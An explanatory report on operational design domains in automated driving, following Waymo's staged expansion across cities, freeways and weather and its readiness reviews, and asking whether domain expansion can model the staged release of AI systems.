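# Operational design domain expansion as a model for staged AI capability release

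## What is an operational design domain, and what would it mean to release AI by widening one?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a manufacturer has designed an automated system to handle, including places, road types, speeds, weather, hours and traffic. The term comes from automated driving. A company that runs driverless taxis usually starts with a small domain, perhaps a few districts of one city, and adds conditions as it gains experience. Adding conditions is ODD expansion, and removing them, whether by the company's choice or a regulator's order, is ODD restriction. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has expanded its domain for years and had to restrict it in 2026.

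Developers of AI systems such as chatbots also release their products in steps, and Waymo's practice is a possible model for them. They would describe a small domain, gather evidence inside it, and widen it only after someone judges the evidence good enough. How well the model fits depends a good deal on what an ODD is and what it leaves out.

### The definition

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions may concern the environment, geography, the time of day, or the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight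 and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them along a prescribed route to a distribution center 30 miles away.

A system has a single ODD with many dimensions, and it operates as designed only when every dimension is within its limits. A permitted street at a permitted hour is still outside the domain if the weather is not permitted. Adding one condition can therefore add several combinations. If a domain covers three road types, two lighting conditions and three kinds of weather, it has 18 combinations, and adding snow creates six more, including a snowy freeway at night. Real domains have far more dimensions than this example.

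Because an ODD is defined by what a system is "designed" to do, it records the manufacturer's intention rather than a test result. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose members included Ford, General Motors and Toyota, explained in its *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) that the manufacturer defines the domain and authorities can impose limits on it, but no third party can work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing the vehicle. Outsiders therefore depend on the manufacturer's description. The limits also don't always show how much the technology can do, since SAE notes that a company may set them for business reasons, such as expected revenue.

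### Two domains written out

The consortium published a model description for an imaginary service in downtown Detroit. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, which the company filed with California regulators in August 2026, describes a real service. The statement shows the service area on a map, and CBS News described the same area in words in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

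| Condition | Model description, downtown Detroit | Waymo in California, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | City center between three highways and a riverside street, except the blocks around two public-safety buildings | The Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California |
| Road types | City streets with lanes at least 12 feet wide | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways |
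| Speed | Up to 35 mph | All speed limits |
| Weather and road surface | Light rain and light snow; no standing water, no snow cover | All rain and fog; no driverless operation in widespread snow or ice |
| Time of day | Daylight | All hours |

Waymo's domain is unusually broad, now limited by little more than geography and snow. According to the California DMV's March 2025 list of permit holders, WeRide could test without a safety driver only in the daytime, and Zoox could do so only at speeds up to 45 mph and in clear conditions, light rain or fog.

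The breadth of Waymo's statement is a weakness because it omits two limits found in the Detroit description, which excludes standing water and lets the operator remove work zones from the route network. Flooded roads and freeway construction zones forced Waymo to pull back in 2026. Waymo does reserve the right to restrict its cars at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather, so finer limits can exist, but they are part of the company's daily operations and the filed statement does not list them.

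### Driving with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 of SAE's scale. A Level 4 system does all the driving inside its ODD and handles its own failures, so no human needs to take over. A Level 3 system also drives, but a person must stay ready to take over when alerted. A Level 5 system would have no ODD limits and could drive wherever a typically skilled human driver could.

An automated driving system's level specifies who drives and its ODD specifies where and when, so neither is very informative alone. As SAE points out, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their domain is so simple. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads in bad weather is harder to build, despite its lower level.

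Rider-only operation is driving with no human driver or safety specialist in the car. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "driverless" and adds the condition that nobody at a remote location is expected to drive either. Waymo's staff can send a car information or direction remotely, but the system keeps driving. In an example from SAE, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote worker sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system that it may proceed.

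Because nobody on board can take the wheel, a driverless car that cannot or should not continue its trip must bring itself to a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Typically it turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help, but in a worse case it stops in its lane. The condition is meant only to lower the risk of a crash, and a stopped car can still cause problems for the traffic behind it. When a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road. San Diego's transit agency cited that episode when it objected to Waymo's expansion, out of concern for its buses and trolleys.

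### Designed, approved and served

"Where Waymo operates" can mean at least three things: the domain Waymo designed the system for, the domain a regulator has approved, and the area where the company will pick up a customer today.

In California, a company needs approval from two agencies to sell driverless rides. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) explains that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where automated vehicles may use public roads, while the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in them. The DMV approved Waymo's larger California area on November 21, 2025. Waymo applied to the commission in January, and the commission's staff approved the new passenger safety plan on August 14, 2026. For almost nine months, Waymo was allowed to drive its cars in the added areas but not to sell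 driverless rides there.

Service can lag behind approval for the company's own reasons as well. Waymo's approved domain included freeways by March 2025, but according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, its robotaxis did not start using California freeways until that November. A company can also cut service quickly. In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides in multiple cities, a day after it had stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars that drove into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

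By mid-November 2026, the three areas all differed on freeways. Waymo's August statement still listed freeways as part of the design, but the DMV had barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways on November 11. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply.

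The distinction matters for evidence because a company's ride record covers only the area it serves. A million trips on city streets do not directly test freeway driving, even if the company was allowed to use the freeway all along.

### General-purpose AI systems, agents and staged release

A robotaxi has one job, while a general-purpose AI system can be used for many tasks that its developer did not list in advance. For example, the same person may ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord, explain a hospital bill and repair a spreadsheet formula in one afternoon.

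An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. To arrange a dental appointment, an agent might check the user's calendar, open the clinic's website, fill in the form and email a confirmation. Unlike the mistakes of a chatbot that only answers, an agent's mistakes take effect in the world before anyone has read them. Stopping is also more complicated for an agent than for a car, which can pull onto the road shoulder. An agent that halts midway through paying a stack of invoices leaves some suppliers paid and others unpaid.

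Staged release means making an AI system available in steps that differ in users, functions, permissions or scale. For example, an email company might first let its own employees use a new assistant to summarize messages, then offer summaries to all its customers, and only later allow the assistant to send replies without asking. The second step adds users and the third adds a permission, and these changes carry different risks.

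Such stages resemble the steps of an ODD expansion, but less closely than they seem to. Waymo adds to the conditions its car can drive in, while the car's job stays the same. The email company changes who uses the assistant and what it may do, but doesn't specify what people will ask of it. Some researchers have proposed writing ODDs for AI systems to make this explicit.

### Four claims to test

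Using ODD expansion as a model for releasing AI means making four claims: the domain can be described, evidence can be gathered before each expansion, someone can refuse to allow it, and it can be reversed. Each claim could hold for robotaxis but not for AI systems, or hold only partly for both.

A description of an operational design domain is useful if an outsider can tell from it whether a given situation falls inside the domain. Waymo's map easily meets this test because it shows whether a street is in the area. The phrase "All rain, fog, and other conditions" is much less useful because a reader can't tell whether it covers a flooded underpass. A description fails when it omits the condition that causes the trouble. That danger is greater for a general-purpose system, where the conditions include whatever a user may type.

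Gathering evidence in advance requires testing the system in the new conditions while a safeguard is still in place. Waymo's safeguard is a trained operator. Webb and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with manual driving in a new place, moves to automated driving with an operator who can take control, and only then removes the operator. California now requires an ordinary car to cover 50,000 miles under a permit for testing with a driver before its maker can get a driverless permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This minimum doesn't account for the conditions the cars encountered. A harder question is whether good results with the safeguard predict good results without it.

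Refusing an expansion requires a person or body with the power to refuse and grounds for doing so. The DMV has that power over Waymo, because a manufacturer may not enlarge its area until the department approves the change. The Public Utilities Commission's staff have a narrower power. When San Diego's transit agency protested, Huneycutt's office replied that it could judge only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, that the DMV was responsible for safe driving, and that local control was a question for a separate rulemaking. A company can also refuse its own expansion through an internal review, which has some value, but the reviewers work for the firm that wants to expand.

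Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit. When cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked streets and emergency crews in August 2023, the department had no smaller penalty, so it arranged for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Under the new regulations, the DMV can cut an ODD by area, road type, weather or hours, and restore what it cut once the manufacturer submits data showing that it has fixed the fault. In November, Waymo lost access to freeways but kept city streets. It could comply at once because it runs every car in its fleet. An AI developer could similarly restrict a model it serves from its own computers, but not copies that customers have downloaded.

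## In what order did Waymo widen its domain?

Waymo first ran cars without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix, on wide streets in a dry climate. It then added denser cities and, several years later, freeways, and it is still working on driving in snow. The steps overlapped a good deal. Waymo was already testing driverless cars on Phoenix freeways the year it brought its service to Los Angeles, and it opened service in ten more cities while its winter program was under way.

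### From one suburb to 15 cities

Waymo started driverless testing near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a public driverless service in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The gaps between openings then shrank from years to months, and later to weeks.

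| Date | Place | What Waymo opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Suburban Phoenix | Driverless testing |
| 2020 | Suburban Phoenix | Public driverless service |
| 2022 | San Francisco | Driverless rides |
| 2024 | Los Angeles | Driverless rides, for everyone from November |
| 2025 | Austin and Atlanta | Driverless rides booked through Uber |
| Early 2026 | Miami | Public rides, after employee-only rides from November 2025 |
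| February 24, 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | Rides for invited members of the public |
| April 2026 | Nashville | Rides for people on an interest list |
| September 1, 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Rides for invited members of the public |
| September 14, 2026 | Las Vegas | Rides for invited members of the public |

The Miami date is approximate. EVMagz reported that Waymo began removing its safety operators there in November 2025 and planned a commercial launch for 2026. By late February, WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* listed Miami among the six areas where Waymo was already carrying passengers.

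By this list, Waymo had reached three cities by the end of 2024, added two in 2025, and added ten in the first nine months of 2026. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) described the February openings as the first time the company had opened to the public in several cities at once.

News reports from November 2026 disagree about the total. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15. The company's own count is easier to check. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026) gave 14 cities on September 1, and Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later, which matches the total in the table.

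Counting cities misses a lot of Waymo's growth, because the company usually opens in part of a city and enlarges the area later. In Los Angeles, its cars covered 79 square miles in January 2025 and 210 by the start of November 2026, when the company added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach. Riders still couldn't go to the city's main airport. According to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*, San Diego opened with about 50 square miles and Nashville with about 60. The nearly 250 square miles in the title were added to five existing service areas within about a week, so the number of cities didn't change.

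### The steps within a city

Waymo calls its routine for a new city a "market entry playbook". The order has stayed much the same: manual driving, automated driving with a specialist aboard, driverless trips for employees, trips for invited riders, and finally a service for everyone.

Before its cars drive in a new place, Waymo builds a detailed three-dimensional map that includes the curbs, lane markers, crosswalks, traffic lights and signs, according to its safety report (Waymo, 2017). A car finds its position by comparing this map with what its sensors detect, instead of relying on GPS. People drive the cars at first, and then the software drives with a trained operator, whom Waymo calls an "autonomous specialist", behind the wheel.

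This second step has generally lasted months. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles’ freeways* reported that Waymo spent months testing in Los Angeles with people in the driver's seat. Electrek reported the same for several of the cities Waymo was preparing in the summer of 2026.

Next, Waymo removes the specialist from the car and carries employees as passengers. This is the largest change in the sequence because nobody in the car can now correct a driving mistake. Using employees limits who rides in the car and gives Waymo passengers who will report problems in detail. It doesn't protect cyclists or other road users, but the small number of trips limits their risk somewhat.

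Waymo then invites members of the public who have signed up through its app. It had admitted nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before it opened either city to everyone, so invitations look more like a way to match demand to the number of cars than a small safety trial. Los Angeles had a waiting list of around 300,000 people, but its fleet was only about 100 cars in January 2025. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reports that Las Vegas started with a few dozen cars.

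At the last step, anyone can download the app and request a ride. Announcements often do not distinguish this step from the one before it. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), posted on July 8, referred to more than ten cities where anyone could download the app and get a ride. Only 11 cities had public riders at the time, and Waymo was still admitting people from interest lists in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, so the number was at most eight. In September, Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that anyone could now hail a ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but Waymo's own announcement told people to sign up and wait for their turn.

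Moving from employees to invited riders and then to everyone adds users, but the streets, hours and weather can stay the same. The number of trips grows, which raises the chance of meeting something rare that was already inside the domain.

Waymo repeats parts of the sequence when it adds something other than a city. In late 2025, Waymo (2025) said employees had begun taking driverless rides at Miami's airport. In July 2026, the company started driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist aboard, even though its software already drove other vehicles with nobody at the wheel. Changing the vehicle changes the system that earlier tests covered, even though the vehicle isn't part of the ODD.

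### Which steps became shorter

Two of the steps have clearly become shorter: the period when only employees can ride, and the period when the public needs an invitation.

| Step | Place | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless operation before a public service | Suburban Phoenix, 2017 to 2020 | 3 years |
| | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, 2025 to 2026 | Under 14 weeks |
| | Las Vegas, 2026 | 10 weeks |
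| | Denver, San Diego and Tampa, 2026 | Under 8 weeks |
| From invited riders to everyone | San Antonio, 2026 | 33 weeks |
| | Houston, 2026 | 25 weeks |
| | Dallas, 2026 | 23 weeks |
| | Nashville, 2026 | 8 to 12 weeks |
| | San Diego and Tampa, 2026 | 6 weeks |

Some of these lengths are upper limits because Waymo announced some steps before they happened. In mid-November 2025 the company expected to start employee rides in the three Texas cities and Orlando within weeks, and public rides began on February 24. For Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo wrote on July 8 that driverless operation would begin "soon", and public rides began on September 1.

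The comparison with Phoenix overstates the change somewhat. Waymo was developing the first service of its kind there, so it spent a good part of the three years on the technology and the business as well as on testing one place. The differences within 2026 are better evidence, since the company and the procedure were largely the same throughout the year. Even so, the Texas cities may have taken longer to open to everyone partly because flooding forced Waymo to stop service there in May. San Diego's date also depended on California's regulators, who approved the passenger service less than three weeks before the first public rides.

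There is less evidence that Waymo shortened the earlier step, when a specialist rides in the car. In October 2025 the company listed Denver among the snowy cities where it had growing operations, and by July 8, 2026 it had not yet removed the specialists there. Preparation therefore took more than eight months, followed by less than two months of employee-only driving. If Denver is typical, Waymo has mostly cut the time between removing the specialist and admitting the public, but still does many months of supervised driving first.

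A shorter employee step is reasonable if a new city is much like the old ones, but Denver, San Diego and Tampa had the shortest step of all even though the equipment was also fairly new. Waymo used these openings, in September 2026, to introduce more riders to its newest vehicle, the Ojai, and to the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, its combination of sensors, computers and software. The Ojai had entered service only in May, and most of the company's experience came from older cars in other places.

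### Night, fog and rain

A company decides when to open a city, and it can plan around sunset because sunset is predictable. Weather limits are harder to keep because fog may arrive in the middle of a trip. A service that can't handle fog then has to stop sending out cars or bring them to a safe stop.

Waymo mostly added these conditions as part of its service in each city rather than launching them separately. The Los Angeles service was available around the clock by January 2025. That October, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions in which the system could already drive. The California statement of August 2026 included all hours and all rain and fog.

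This makes the order of weather conditions harder to reconstruct than the order of cities. A claim that the cars can handle rain doesn't specify the heaviest rain they drove in without a specialist, or how often they did so. Rain also differs by city. Phoenix has short, violent storms, and Houston can get enough rain to cover a road with water.

### Snow and ice

Waymo described its preparation for snow in advance. *Creating an all-weather Driver* sets out four steps, starting with understanding the conditions. Snowfall can range from a light dusting to a whiteout, and the road beneath may be plowed, slushy, covered or icy. Waymo collected examples by driving tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

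The second step was to design equipment and software for those conditions. Heating elements and a cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor traction. A car can also share information about the conditions with the rest of its city's fleet.

Waymo then tested the system on public roads in snowy cities and at closed facilities, where it made cars lose traction on ice. It used simulation for events too unusual to wait for, such as the previous winter's snowfall in New Orleans, which Waymo described as a once-in-100-years event. The fourth step is to open service once the technology and operations have passed the company's safety review, with guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions.

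According to the same post, the new system learned from more than 100 million driverless miles, so the tens of thousands of miles in snow equaled less than a tenth of one percent of that figure. The larger total is still useful for things that snow doesn't change, such as who goes first at a four-way stop, but it is little help in predicting how far a car slides on ice. The snow miles also covered many conditions, and a few thousand miles on well-plowed roads wouldn't do much to prepare the system for black ice.

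Waymo has opened less than the program might suggest. Its California statement still excluded driverless operation in widespread snow or ice in August 2026, ten months after the post. Waymo took its first public riders in Denver, where winters are normally snowy, on September 1. The weather was warm and the announcement doesn't mention snow, so the launch did not show that Waymo could carry the public through snow. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post of October 14 announced that service in San Diego and Tampa was open to everyone, but it did not include Denver and gave no reason.

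### Freeways

Waymo took longer to expand to freeways than to any recent city. Before 2024, it had driven millions of freeway miles in trucks and cars with a specialist present, and it increased its passenger-car testing during 2023. On January 8, 2024, Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced that the company would let employees in Phoenix take freeway trips without a specialist in the car.

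The commercial reason for adding freeways was speed. Waymo estimated that a trip from the Phoenix airport to northern Scottsdale could be 50% faster by freeway than on city streets. Until then, its public service had avoided freeways, so customers had to take the slower route.

A year later, in January 2025, Waymo said that its employees would begin riding in driverless cars on Los Angeles freeways, but gave no date for customers. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that the company had operated freeway rides for employees and their guests for more than a year before opening them to the public.

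Customers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area got access to freeway rides on November 12, 2025. The employee step had lasted 22 months in Phoenix and about ten months in Los Angeles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the rides were available 24 hours a day and went first to users who had opted in to new features. Even for those users, the app chose a freeway only when it would make the trip substantially faster, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

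Waymo limited the number of riders, but it didn't start with daylight or quiet hours and add other times later. It also enlarged its Bay Area service on the same day it introduced freeway rides. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced that the cars would now serve the whole Peninsula between San Francisco and San Jose, including San Jose's airport. If incidents had then increased, Waymo would have had more trouble working out which change was responsible.

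#### Why road miles weren't enough

Jacobs points out in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that freeways have no pedestrians or complicated intersections, which makes them simpler than city streets in some ways. But the car has to merge, react to abrupt braking and choose among exit lanes, all at higher speeds and with less time for each decision. In a statement about the launch, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

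Freeways are difficult partly because critical events are rarer there. A car can drive for hours without meeting anything dangerous, and those hours provide little evidence about what it would do in an emergency. Suppose a hazard occurs independently, on average once every two million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles has about a 37% chance of never encountering it. The fleet would need to drive about six million miles to reduce that chance to 5%, and even then it would probably have only a few examples to learn from.

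Waymo therefore added tests on closed courses and in simulation, where engineers can create the hazard on purpose. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* explains that the company combined all three kinds of testing to gather enough examples. On a closed course, engineers can test real cars and brakes in dangerous situations without endangering the public. Simulation allows far more repetitions, but the results are only as good as the simulated cars, roads and drivers.

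Waymo most often linked track testing and simulation by staging a scenario on a test track, such as its 113-acre site called Castle, recording what happened and reproducing it in simulation (Waymo, 2022). It drew ideas for scenarios partly from public databases of severe collisions and partly from its own driving. For example, after its cars met crowds looking at holiday decorations in San Francisco, Waymo staged a pedestrian breaking away from a group and into the car's path. The procedure works just as well for freeway scenarios, such as a car braking suddenly.

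Waymo relied heavily on simulation long before it opened freeways. In its September 2020 safety report, Waymo (2020) gave totals of more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 15 billion in simulation, or roughly 750 simulated miles for each real one. Simulation makes much more testing possible, but a simulated mile isn't worth as much as a real one, because engineers have to think of a hazard, or find a record of it, before they can simulate it. Road driving is slow, but it can produce situations that nobody had thought to include.

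In its freeway announcement of November 2025, Waymo cited "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and guests, along with "comprehensive testing". The announcement doesn't give the number of those miles the cars drove without a specialist, or the number of critical events they met. Waymo also worked with police and state safety agencies on procedures for freeway driving. The preparation was long and varied, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement how thoroughly it covered any particular hazard.

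#### More freeway cities, and a step back

At the end of 2025, Waymo planned to offer freeway rides in more cities the following year, and it had named Austin and Atlanta as future locations. By November 2026, riders could use freeways in Austin and Miami as well as in the original three areas, but not in Atlanta. In August, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless freeway testing in Dallas, which it called "the final step" before offering those routes to the public.

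The service had already stopped once, between May and July, before Waymo suspended it in all five areas in November after California's order. Kelety reported that the company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This returned freeway driving to the stage it had moved past in Phoenix almost three years earlier.

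## How does Waymo decide that it may take the next step?

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds a readiness review before any major change, such as a safety-relevant software release, a new service area or a new vehicle. In the review, Waymo formally decides whether a given version of the system may operate in a given domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses and explains who makes the decision. All nine authors worked for Waymo, so the paper is the company's own account.

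### What a review approves

An approval covers one combination of software, hardware and vehicle for one use, such as ride-hailing, and specifies the ODD, the locations and the size of the deployment. The Ojai in Los Angeles is therefore a separate candidate for approval from the Jaguar I-PACE that was already driving there, even if both cars drive on the same streets in the same weather.

Waymo's standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk. Reviewers estimate the risk that remains after the engineers have made their fixes and decide whether it is low enough. They can also approve a limited release, which might leave out a difficult condition such as denser fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total miles, or allow fewer miles in one city than in another. For example, two cities may both have rain within the approved range, but if downpours are less predictable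 in one of them, Waymo can start with less driving there.

A cap on miles limits the harm from a mistaken approval. If a release causes one serious crash every 10 million miles on average, a cap of one million miles leaves about a 10% chance of such a crash before the next decision. The cap also limits what Waymo can learn, since a million miles without a crash would be weak evidence that the release was safe.

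### The twelve criteria

An acceptance criterion is a stated test that the evidence must pass in a readiness review. Eight of Waymo's twelve criteria are fairly simple to describe.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analyzed hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced each risk that exceeds its target |
| Cybersecurity | Staff have assessed how easily an attack could succeed and how much damage it could do, and have dealt with the serious weaknesses |
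| Verification and validation | Every requirement has a measurable test, and staff have assessed the risk of any requirement that hasn't passed |
| Rules of the road | The software reaches minimum scores in traffic-law scenarios and meets targets for compliance on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | The combined results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists are good enough |
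| Conservative severity estimates | Staff have rated each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and resolved it |
| Risk management | Managers have approved each remaining risk above "very low", and staff are resolving these risks on time |
| Field safety | Staff monitor the cars in service for new risks and can suspend some or all of the service |

Several of these criteria measure whether Waymo has finished its planned work, as well as how the car performs. This is useful because a company in a hurry might skip an analysis. But finishing every planned analysis doesn't prove that the plan covered every hazard. If no engineer thinks of a hazard, nobody writes a requirement for it or tests the car against it.

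### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

Collision avoidance testing covers emergencies that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light, in which the car has to brake or swerve at once. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo runs its software through a library of such scenarios in simulation and compares the outcomes with those of a model driver.

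The model driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", because it is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. Its reaction times come from data on people who were watching the road when a conflict began. No real person is this attentive all the time, so the model is a higher standard than an average driver. When Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced the responding driver with the model, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%.

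Waymo also gives the model an advantage that no person has by simulating it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeping the best of the three results. A human would have to pick one maneuver, so Waymo's software can occasionally do worse than the model and still do as well as a good driver could.

For each scenario, Waymo records whether there is a collision and whether it is serious. A collision between vehicles is serious if the estimated chance of a severe injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for most people on foot or on two wheels, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

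Waymo then adds up the results within groups of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. Suppose the model driver crashes in 12 of the 100 scenarios in a group, and Waymo's software crashes in 10. The software has done well enough on collisions in that group, even if it crashed in a few scenarios where the model didn't. A good result in one group can't make up for a poor result in another. Waymo also gives the model faster reactions in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those groups harder to pass.

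In 2022, Waymo's standard was to match or beat the model in every group. Favarò and colleagues write that the minimum passing scores vary between groups, but they don't give the scores.

The test is deliberately narrow. Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the result isn't a crash rate. Other parts of the review cover sensor failures. The test also excludes secondary collisions, such as a driver rear-ending the car after it brakes hard for a cyclist.

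Waymo relies on simulation here because it needs results within several weeks of choosing a software version, which is too little time to repeat every scenario on a track. Each time it prepares to start driverless operation, it first checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track did, so its errors should tend to make the software look worse than it is. But the car can safely hit only a soft target, so the check is less informative about high-speed conflicts between vehicles, which matter most on freeways.

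### Changing the test when the domain changes

A library of emergencies from one place may omit some that are common in another, so Waymo's engineers prepare a coverage assessment when the ODD changes. They compare the new domain with earlier ones and record which scenarios they carried over and which they created.

Kusano and colleagues illustrate this with Waymo's move from Chandler and nearby suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The suburban domain had roundabouts and speed limits of up to 45 mph. The new domain had no roundabouts and a top limit of 30 mph, but it had intersections with light-rail tracks. Engineers could drop the scenarios that no longer applied, but they kept a core set that applies almost anywhere, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

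Next, the engineers looked for gaps, using data from cars that had driven in the new areas with specialists aboard. Emergencies were too rare to count, so they counted situations that could lead to one. They found 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians as in the suburbs. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco. Scooter and skateboard riders passing within 3 meters of the car at more than 11 mph were 17 times more frequent.

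The old library included scooters that traveled along the road or stayed in a crosswalk. It had poor coverage of riders who start in a crosswalk and suddenly leave it, or who ride the wrong way down the street. Waymo staged a rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk on a closed course, and made the scenario harder by parking a pickup truck near the corner to hide the rider.

This is a sensible way to find differences that appear in ordinary driving, but it is weaker for conditions that didn't occur while the specialists collected data, such as a storm that comes once in ten years. For those, Waymo has to rely on crash records, its experience elsewhere and its engineers' imagination.

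### Crash rates, blocked traffic and the worst cases

To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates how many collisions the new release would have per million miles at each level of severity. It compares these rates with a human benchmark, which it adjusts to make the comparison fair.

The estimate includes real and simulated collisions. Suppose a specialist takes the wheel because a truck is drifting into the lane, and no crash happens. Engineers can simulate what the software would have done if the specialist hadn't acted. If the simulated car hits the truck, the event adds to the predicted rate. This lets Waymo learn from near misses, although the result depends on how the simulated truck driver behaves.

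Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference from the human benchmark, and whether the new release does worse than earlier ones. They check particular types of interaction, because a release can do well on average but poorly in one type. This criterion complements the model-driver test, since a release could have a low overall crash rate but respond badly to a rare emergency, or respond well to emergencies but have too many minor crashes in parking lots.

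A car can also cause trouble by stopping. Under the impeded progress criterion, Waymo predicts how often its cars will stop improperly, slow down too much or become stranded, meaning that staff have to retrieve them. Waymo sets target rates for problems near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, and cars that can't finish a trip or accept another. These targets depend partly on the size of the deployment. Waymo also estimates how much these events add to the collision rate.

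This criterion is a check on the minimal risk condition. A car that pulls over whenever it is unsure might rarely hit anything, but it could hold up a bus or an ambulance. Average rates can also hide stops that happen close together. A hundred cars that stop in the same hour can block a district, as San Francisco's power outage suggested, but the annual rate could be the same if they stopped on a hundred different days and were only a nuisance.

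The high-severity assessment focuses on situations that could badly injure someone. Waymo first checks how well its tests cover the dangerous scenarios it can reasonably foresee, and then how the software performs in them. Reviewers consider conflicts the car starts as well as those where it responds to someone else.

Waymo also has to judge how many dangerous scenarios it hasn't thought of yet. One indicator is how often staff discover new ones. If a month of testing in a new city turns up several unfamiliar dangers, Waymo's list is probably far from complete. If months pass without a new one, reviewers can be more confident in the list, provided the cars were tested in the conditions they will later drive in. For example, testing in a dry summer won't reveal many of the dangers of a wet winter.

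### Who decides, and what happens afterwards

Waymo divides the decision among three groups. A technical expert owns and runs each method, recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A Safety Framework Steering Committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews these reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision, including any limits on miles, cities or the speed of the rollout.

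The board also approves the targets, and Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each round of evaluation. If managers instead chose the passing score after seeing the results, they could set it just below what the software had achieved.

Waymo runs other reviews at the same time. Before expanding to freeways, for example, it has to establish that its support staff and incident teams can handle freeway operations. A new sensor suite or vehicle may need an extra review. Waymo also tries out new safety criteria for information only, and may later add them to the formal list.

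After approval, Waymo releases the software gradually and compares its performance with the predictions that the approval partly relied on. This is the first direct test of those predictions. If the cars have more near misses or stranded vehicles than the reviewers expected, the field safety team can escalate the problem and Waymo can restrict or suspend the service. Waymo also uses the results in the next review. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted an active one, but they don't describe either case.

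### Why there is no overall score

Waymo argues persuasively that it needs so many criteria because no single metric covers the risk. Reviewers can learn little from a low crash rate about whether a hacker could interfere with the car, and good results in staged emergencies don't show that the car will keep out of a fire engine's way. Favarò and colleagues also argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number.

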